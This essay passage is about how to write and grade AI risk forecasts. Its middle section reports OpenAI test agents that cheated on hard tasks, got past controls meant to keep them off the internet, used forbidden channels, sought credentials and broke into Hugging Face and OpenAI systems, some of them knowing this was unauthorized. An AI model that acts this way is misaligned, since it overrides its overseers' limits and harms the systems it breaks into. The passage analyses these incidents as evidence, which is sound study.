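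Barnett answered that this missed the point, because his claim was about whether humans could get a usable value judgment from a machine, and he had never accused them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. One defender of MIRI replied that phoning a stranger to ask what is good also gives a usable judgment, yet nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system making it.

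The two sides mostly agreed about how GPT-4 behaved but disagreed about how likely that behavior was under MIRI's old theory. For illustration, its probability might have been 0.6 under an optimistic rival theory. If MIRI's theory implied that nobody would get a usable account of human values from an AI until it was nearly superintelligent, the probability under that theory might have been 0.1, and GPT-4's behavior would favor the optimistic theory six to one. If MIRI's theory implied only that AI would understand values without caring about them, the probability might have been 0.4, and the ratio would be only three to two.

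MIRI's documents support both readings. One version of its research agenda warned that an AI that could work out its makers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them, which is what Yudkowsky and the others say they meant. The same passage called it implausible, if not impossible, to write those intentions out in full for a machine. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to have such good language skills so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

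Barnett seems right that MIRI presented specifying values as a serious difficulty and that this difficulty now looks smaller. But the change is only modest evidence about alignment as a whole, because an AI that can describe good behavior may still behave badly. Defenders of MIRI also considered the success of deep learning bad news overall, because people can't easily see what such systems are trying to do.

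### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know which AI model the attacker had used. It said the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting."

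Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had been taking internal cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Without any human directing them to, they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

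A grader working on July 16 might reasonably have counted the intrusion as a success for the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. By July 21 a different actor had been identified, and the grader would have had to withdraw that credit because the report excludes unintended harms, even though the victim and the damage were the same.

It is less obvious which theory of misalignment the intrusion supports. OpenAI identifies cheating as a main cause. Agents stuck on very hard tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many already had the right answer by cheating but kept going because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. The later break-ins therefore did not improve their scores.

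The intrusion seems to fit the cheating theory from the invented example, but it also fits a better version of the power theory. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources because resources are useful, and passing a test is a goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might help the group. Omohundro's version makes the intrusion unsurprising, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories may be close to one.

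Other details separate the theories better. Some agents noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorized and carried on, which fits the argument that an AI can understand what people want without caring enough about it. That argument fits less well with the agents that refused to take part on ethical grounds. OpenAI also found that giving the model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This fits poorly with the view that the agents had a fixed desire for power, and better with the view that models behave well mainly in the settings where their makers trained them to.

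People who have read the same accounts draw different lessons from them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not, and that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for regarding the problem as mostly prosaic. The outside evidence is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The changes in behavior during training, which matter most for explaining where the cheating came from, happened earlier.

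### When a model grades the old warnings

The intrusion prompted Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, to ask how prescient the early AI safety community had been. He gave Anthropic's model Claude four works written before 2015: a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, Omohundro's 2008 paper, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation among Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. He asked Claude how accurate each work seemed and which of its claims were most clearly wrong.

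According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book were mostly right about the problem but mostly wrong about the technology. It also judged that some of the drives Omohundro predicted had appeared, although in systems unlike those he expected. Of the participants in the conversation, Claude found Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient.

These verdicts resemble "right harm, wrong route," and they leave open whether the route mattered to the argument. If Bostrom's reasons for expecting misaligned goals would apply to any powerful AI, a mistake about how people would build it barely weakens the theory. If those reasons depended on AI being a simple program with an explicit goal set by its makers, the misbehavior of language models needs another explanation. A grader has to go through the reasoning step by step to find out which is the case,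 and a one-line summary can't show whether Claude did.

Claude also knew how things had turned out, which left it open to something like hindsight bias. Its training data probably included years of argument between admirers and critics of these works, so it may have repeated a popular verdict instead of reaching its own. Muehlhauser asked the question because an event resembling the warnings had just occurred. He had taken part in one of the four documents, as had Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. Muehlhauser had Claude check its own findings for errors but said he hadn't vetted them himself, so they are best used as a list of passages for people to look up.

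In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he now has much more trust in the people whose worries about AI he dismissed as speculative in 2015. But he says that they disagreed among themselves then and still do, and that they shared an openness to the idea that AI could soon matter enormously. Their record is a good reason to listen to their next forecast about AI progress, but a weaker reason to believe any particular theory of why AI would be dangerous, since people who held conflicting theories share the same credit. Matthews works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, though changing his mind seems to have hurt his pride.

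### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, links capabilities to dangers in a way that graders can check as events unfold. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and quickly build superhuman systems that can take control from people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

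The 65% comes from averaging the results by category. Averaging the 15 quantitative predictions individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. This is a sensible reason, and the choice gave them a worse grade. The individual results varied widely. The scenario had the best score on a programming test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

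The qualitative grades are less firm. The authors gave a passing grade to the prediction that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs, because agents had become more autonomous, even though few people seemed to use them that way. They admitted that some passages were already true when published. The scenario also said there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but xAI's Grok then called itself "MechaHitler," partly because users had prompted it. The authors flagged this as a possible miss.

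None of this is much evidence for or against the scenario's central claim. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up dramatically and someone who expects steady progress could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to one. The authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid part would have fallen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

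An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* claims that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its maintainer, who works on AI projects, found that most capability predictions were running late, but many predictions about safety, security and government were on time or early. The main example is an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a fictional model does so in the scenario.

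If this pattern is real, it is bad for the public and also counts against part of the theory. When a harm arrives before its supposed cause, either something else caused it or people measured the supposed cause badly. Bad measurement seems more likely here. Finding software flaws is itself a capability, so the example mostly shows that a programming test was a poor guide to hacking ability. The tracker's overall score also depends on which predictions are counted. The 27 predictions it rates as confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of all 53, but 87% of the 31 left after removing those it calls "emerging" or not yet testable.

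### Can people foresee the end without the path?

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario about the years to 2026, which he grades with Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He correctly predicted that in 2025 there would be AI agents that could browse the internet and work for long periods. He expected companies to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used math, coding and web research tasks. He calls his prediction about the training "totally wrong."

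He made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be once people had a given technology. That reasoning holds up fairly well despite his mistake about games, because companies did turn language models into agents by training them on tasks. He also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps. He accepts that he was probably wrong, but adds that the effect might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. This is possible, but it resembles the excuses Tetlock's experts made.

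People who warn of catastrophe from superintelligent AI often claim that they can predict the outcome without predicting how it will come about. This can be reasonable. For example, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

Critics reply that such warnings can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Barnett had also complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make distinctive predictions about events before the catastrophe. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis on similar grounds, because he thought their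 followers could adjust them to explain any conceivable event (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

One answer is that the complaint applies equally to optimists. If two theories predict the same events until superintelligence arrives, neither is more testable before then. This is correct, but it supports uncertainty between them more than it supports a high probability of doom. A claim that nobody can check yet may still be true, but high confidence in it is harder to justify.

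The chess example has a similar weakness. People are confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner because beginners have lost to grandmasters many times. There is no such record for superintelligent AI, so confidence about the outcome has to come from an argument, and some steps of that argument have consequences for current systems. One such step concerns whether training reliably gives an AI the goals its makers intended.

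A theory that makes predictions about present systems can lose support as well as gain it. Suppose it gave a 0.6 chance to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face by the end of 2026, and a rival theory gave 0.3. The intrusion then favors the theory two to one, but no such intrusion would have favored the rival by nearly as much, 0.7 to 0.4. Anyone who counts the intrusion as evidence of misalignment should also accept that its absence would have been reassuring. Those who hold that only the final outcome was predictable can't use the intrusion as support, because their theory makes no predictions about present systems, which is also why GPT-4's good behavior doesn't count against it.

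## How to write AI risk predictions that can be graded

An author can add a missing deadline, threshold or list of possible culprits before anyone knows the outcome, which usually takes less work than arguing afterwards about what it should have been.

### Seven steps

1. State the harm class by who gets hurt and how badly, in terms that people already measure. Almost any bad week can pass for "major disruption," but a million people without power for a day is a fact somebody can check.
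2. List the plausible routes, word them so that only one can apply, and add a catch-all outcome for everything else. Without a catch-all, the listed routes share all the probability, and a surprise leaves the judge with no correct answer.
3. Give a probability to the class, and then to each route on the assumption that the class happens. People need the two for different decisions, and an honest forecaster expects the best score on both.
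4. Name the deadline, the source of evidence and the judges. After the event, people will prefer whichever source and judges support them.
5. Fix the scoring weights, because anyone who sets them later can choose the winner.
6. State which precautions the forecast assumes. Otherwise the author can claim that the warning prevented any harm that never came.
7. Say what would count against the underlying theory, preferably something that could happen before the deadline. An author who can't think of anything has a forecast but no test of the theory.

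### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI agents will cause major disruption of critical infrastructure by the end of 2028. If it happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals directed the agents, 25% that a state did, 10% that an AI system acted without instruction, and 15% that the cause was something else or is unclear. Her numbers are invented, but Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that attackers have used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October 2026.

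| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Harm | At least one million people in the United States lose electricity, running water, phone service or access to their bank accounts for 24 hours or more |
| Role of AI | AI agents acted on the systems that failed, or on systems those depend on, and the outage would not have happened that month if the same people had used only ordinary software |
| Route | Whoever directed the agents in the first such outage: criminals, a state, nobody (the AI system acted without instruction), or other/unclear |
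| Dates | The outage begins in 2027 or 2028; evidence counts until the end of 2030 |
| Evidence | Written incident reports from the operator, its regulator or a federal agency |
| Judges | Three people she names now, including one who finds her 30% far too high and one who finds it far too low; if no two agree on the route, it is "other/unclear" |
| Weights | Class and route count equally |

She limits the evidence to written reports because officials make many different claims in the days after a failure. In November 2026, US airlines, banks, Microsoft's email service and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). "SI" is short for "super intelligence," the term that an executive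 order tells officials to use for AI. Mullin also said he was 98% certain it wasn't a cyberattack (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). The two remarks are compatible, but a judge who relied on interviews could have used them to support either answer. The criteria should also define agents by what they do, since official reports may not use the word "AI."

The forecaster must also decide whether to add outages like these together. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought they probably weren't connected. A question about rogue AI on the site Mantic combines deaths caused by different AI systems if they occur within 365 days. That rule suits a question about AI's total toll, but here it could count a year of small failures as one "major disruption." The forecaster therefore adds outages together only if the same agents or the same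 faulty update caused them.

Her 30% estimate already allows for the precautions she expects. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that, by July 2027, the government will require utilities and banks to keep manual backups. She puts the chance of the harm at 25% if it does and 40% if it doesn't, which gives a weighted average of 30%.

Her theory is that a shortage of skilled attackers has kept infrastructure fairly safe, and that AI agents will end the shortage. It would count against the theory if federal agencies reported ten times as many break-ins by AI agents in 2028 as in 2026, yet attackers caused no more outages than before. A rival view is that something else protects these systems, such as the difficulty of controlling physical equipment. If reported break-ins do rise tenfold, she puts the chance of no increase in outages at 10% under her theory and 60% under the rival view. Seeing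 no increase would then favor the rival view six to one.

### Two borderline cases

The November outages make a good borderline example because AI contributed to some of them without attacking anything. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) explains that engineers rushed to patch software flaws because AI models were finding them so quickly. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed.

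Suppose such a patch cuts off a million people for a day. The engineers wouldn't have rushed without AI, so a judge who asked only whether the outage would have happened without AI might answer yes to the forecast question. Under the forecaster's criteria, the answer is no, because an agent has to have acted on the failed systems. If the bank's own AI agent installs the patch as instructed and causes the outage, the answer becomes yes, provided the engineers wouldn't have caused the same outage with ordinary software. The route is then "other/unclear," since the bank is neither a criminal nor a state and the agent did what it was told.

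The other example is an attack that people and agents carry out together. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes tools that automate a break-in from scouting the target to stealing the data, while people choose the targets and supervise. If criminals use such a tool to black out a city, the harm counts and the route is "criminals." An AI system acts "without instruction" only if nobody told it to break into systems of that kind, as with the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face. Stealing a utility's files doesn't count by either route, because nobody loses service. The rogue AI question on Mantic excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool. That exclusion is reasonable for a question about rogue AI, but here it would rule out the attacks the forecaster considers most likely.

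### Grading three outcomes

The table shows her log scores (lower is better) next to the total for a rival who gave the harm class 10% and each of the four routes 25%.

| Outcome | Class | Route | Her total | Rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such outage | 0.357 | None | 0.357 | 0.105 |
| Criminals direct the agents | 1.204 | 0.693 | 1.897 | 3.689 |
| An AI system acts without instruction | 1.204 | 2.303 | 3.507 | 3.689 |

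If an uninstructed AI system causes the outage, she still beats the rival, but only because she gave the outage a higher probability. Her score for the route is worse, at 2.303 against the rival's 1.386. If she had forecast only an outage caused by criminals, at 15%, this outage would have given her an excellent log score of 0.163, the same as if there had been no outage.

### Why detail is persuasive

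A detailed warning can seem more likely than a general one, even though adding a condition can never raise a probability. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%.

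Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave it a 2.2% chance of happening somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance of happening because of an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. A motive can have the same effect. Two groups of students read about a businessman under police investigation. One group ranked how likely it was that he "killed one of his employees." The other ranked the same crime with a motive added, to keep the employee from talking to the police, and on average ranked it as more likely.

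Nobody in these comparisons saw both versions, so no one contradicted themselves. But readers of a warning usually see only one version too. Tversky and Kahneman chose problems that would bring out the error, so we can't tell from their results how common it is.

They also found that two changes to the question made the error less common. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the combination a higher figure. That fell to 31% among people who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the question asked about "100 participants" instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11%. Forecasters can make both changes by imagining 100 versions of the next two years, counting those with a major outage, and then dividing that number among the routes.

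### How large the catch-all should be

Forecasters are likely to make the catch-all category too small. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how often various faults keep a car from starting. Those who saw the full list gave 7.8% to "all other problems." Another group saw a list that omitted ignition faults, starting-system faults and mischief, so their "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did almost as badly.

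*Support Theory*, a 1994 article by Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers an explanation. According to its abstract, people judge descriptions of events, and "unpacking" a description into particular possibilities makes it seem more likely. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this on 59 doctors, who read about a woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two possible diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Others saw three more diagnoses and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above".

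Unpacking can also inflate the whole forecast. Redelmeier and colleagues split another 52 doctors into four groups and asked each group for the probability of one possible outcome for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. Someone who estimates each AI threat separately and adds up the results may overestimate the probability of the harm class, while someone who never lists the threats may underestimate it. It is best to estimate the probability both ways and explain any difference.

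The forecaster in the example could check her 15% for the catch-all by listing what it covers: a company's own agent following a bad instruction, an activist, a disgruntled employee, and an attacker nobody ever identifies. If these together seem to warrant 25%, she should raise it. She should include ordinary possibilities, because a list of only exotic accidents might persuade her to lower the figure when she should raise it. In a study co-written by the psychologist Wisniewski, breaking an event down into atypical examples made it seem less likely.

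### What scenarios are good for

A vivid scenario is usually a chain of steps that each seem likely, while a class of harm can happen in many separate ways that each seem unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes the chain seem more probable even when the two are equally probable. A good story about AI can therefore make its own route to harm look too likely and other routes too unlikely, which leads people to guard against the wrong route. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Conjunction Fallacy*, inviting readers to count the details in their favorite futurist's predictions.

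But an improbable scenario can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible. A utility that acts out an attack hour by hour may discover that all its emergency phone numbers are on the network that just failed, and it would need those numbers whoever the attacker was. A scenario becomes dangerous when someone treats its coherence as an estimate of its probability. Authors should print the probability of the whole class of harm beside the scenario and say that the scenario is one small part of that class.

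*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends giving scenarios concrete triggers that would force planners to revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. These triggers are useful because readers can see a scenario failing before its end date. Metaculus has also combined forecasting with scenario analysis, in a two-day workshop where its professional forecasters and subject experts used scenarios to compare policies for reducing AI risk.

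### What forecasting projects already do

The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on the hardest of the seven steps, finding early evidence for or against a theory. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters," people with excellent forecasting records on general questions. The researchers asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, each at least 10% likely, would substantially change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 forecast questions.

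Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the extinction risk. The researchers combined these estimates into a "value of information," which is high only if an event is reasonably likely and persuasive. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average.

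Some of the questions are very specific. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. That is much easier to check than "loss of human control." The extinction question is less precise because it requires AI to be "a proximate cause," so the judge has to sort out the causes.

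Eight forecasters are too few to establish which questions matter most, and the method required more than 20 interviews. The informativeness scores also depend on what people said would change their minds, and they may have been wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten of the questions open to the public.

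Metaculus's older Ragnarök series already has the beginnings of nested questions. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists its September 2023 forecasts for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. AI had 6.2%, nuclear war 2.9% and "other risks" 1.5%. AI made up about half of the total for all causes, yet a copy of Metaculus's direct question, saved in June 2026, shows only a 25% chance that AI would be responsible if a catastrophe occurs. The dates and the forecasters differ, so it is hard to say whether anyone was inconsistent. Asking each forecaster about the class and all the routes at the same time would avoid this problem. It would also help to ask only about the first catastrophe, since there could be more than one by 2100.

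Experts can disagree widely even when the set of questions is complete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that they often dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the probabilities, which is another reason to include a generous catch-all.

### A protocol for old warnings

Nobody can add a probability or a deadline to a warning from 2019, but graders can keep their own choices visible.

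Graders should first quote the original sentence, with its date and enough of the surrounding text to show what it was about. Next, they should list the ways the sentence could have been read at the time, using the author's other statements, the precautions the author recommended and what readers wrote before the outcome. They should exclude any reading first proposed after the harm. They should then mark the harm class, modality, actor, mechanism, severity and date separately, writing "not stated" where the author gave none. Finally, they should publish a strict grade, based on the narrowest reasonable reading, and a broad grade, based on the widest.

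ODNI's 2019 sentence about foreign deepfakes gets a strict grade of "not established," with the 2020 election as the deadline, and a broad grade of "right," with no deadline. Its severity grade is "not stated."

Blind grading helps, but the graders should also include people who disagree about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* offers an example, a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views of the risk. If a skeptic and a worried expert both mark a warning "right," their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two graders from the same camp. If they differ, they should publish both marks and say whether they disagree about the facts, the wording or the theory. They should not average "right" and "wrong" into "partly right," because neither of them believes that grade.

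### Does precision invite gaming?

People can exploit exact criteria. A utility could restore power after 23 hours to stay below the threshold, and a forecaster could fill a record with easy questions. Long deadlines cause problems too. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on human extinction is to give it the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to care about the score if it happens. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* replied that the forecaster will almost certainly be dead by 2100 anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh concern for the score. The commenter conceded that the strategy may tempt people when deadlines are closer.

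These are real problems, but vague warnings are easier to exploit, because forecasters can change what they meant and no one can prove it. Forecasters can make thresholds less tempting to exploit by giving probabilities for several of them, such as 100,000, one million and ten million people. Comparing forecasters with others who answered the same questions removes most of the benefit of choosing easy questions. For distant catastrophes, graders have to rely on earlier events that bear on the theory. Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists methods for encouraging truthful long-run forecasts among the institute's current work, so this problem isn't solved.

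### Can a public warning be this complicated?

Most people won't read a table of criteria, and a warning can't protect anyone if nobody reads it. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives in May 2023, that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority." The statement got a great deal of attention. A version with conditional probabilities would probably have got fewer signatures, since people who agree that a risk is serious often disagree about how large it is and where it comes from.

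The short version of a prediction can still include most of what a grader needs. "There is about a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 AI agents will cut off power, water, phones or banking for a million Americans for a day" fits in a headline or a speech. The speaker can publish the routes, judges and weights in a separate document the same day. When many people sign one statement, each signer can add their own probabilities to that document, so the statement stays simple and graders can score the signers separately.
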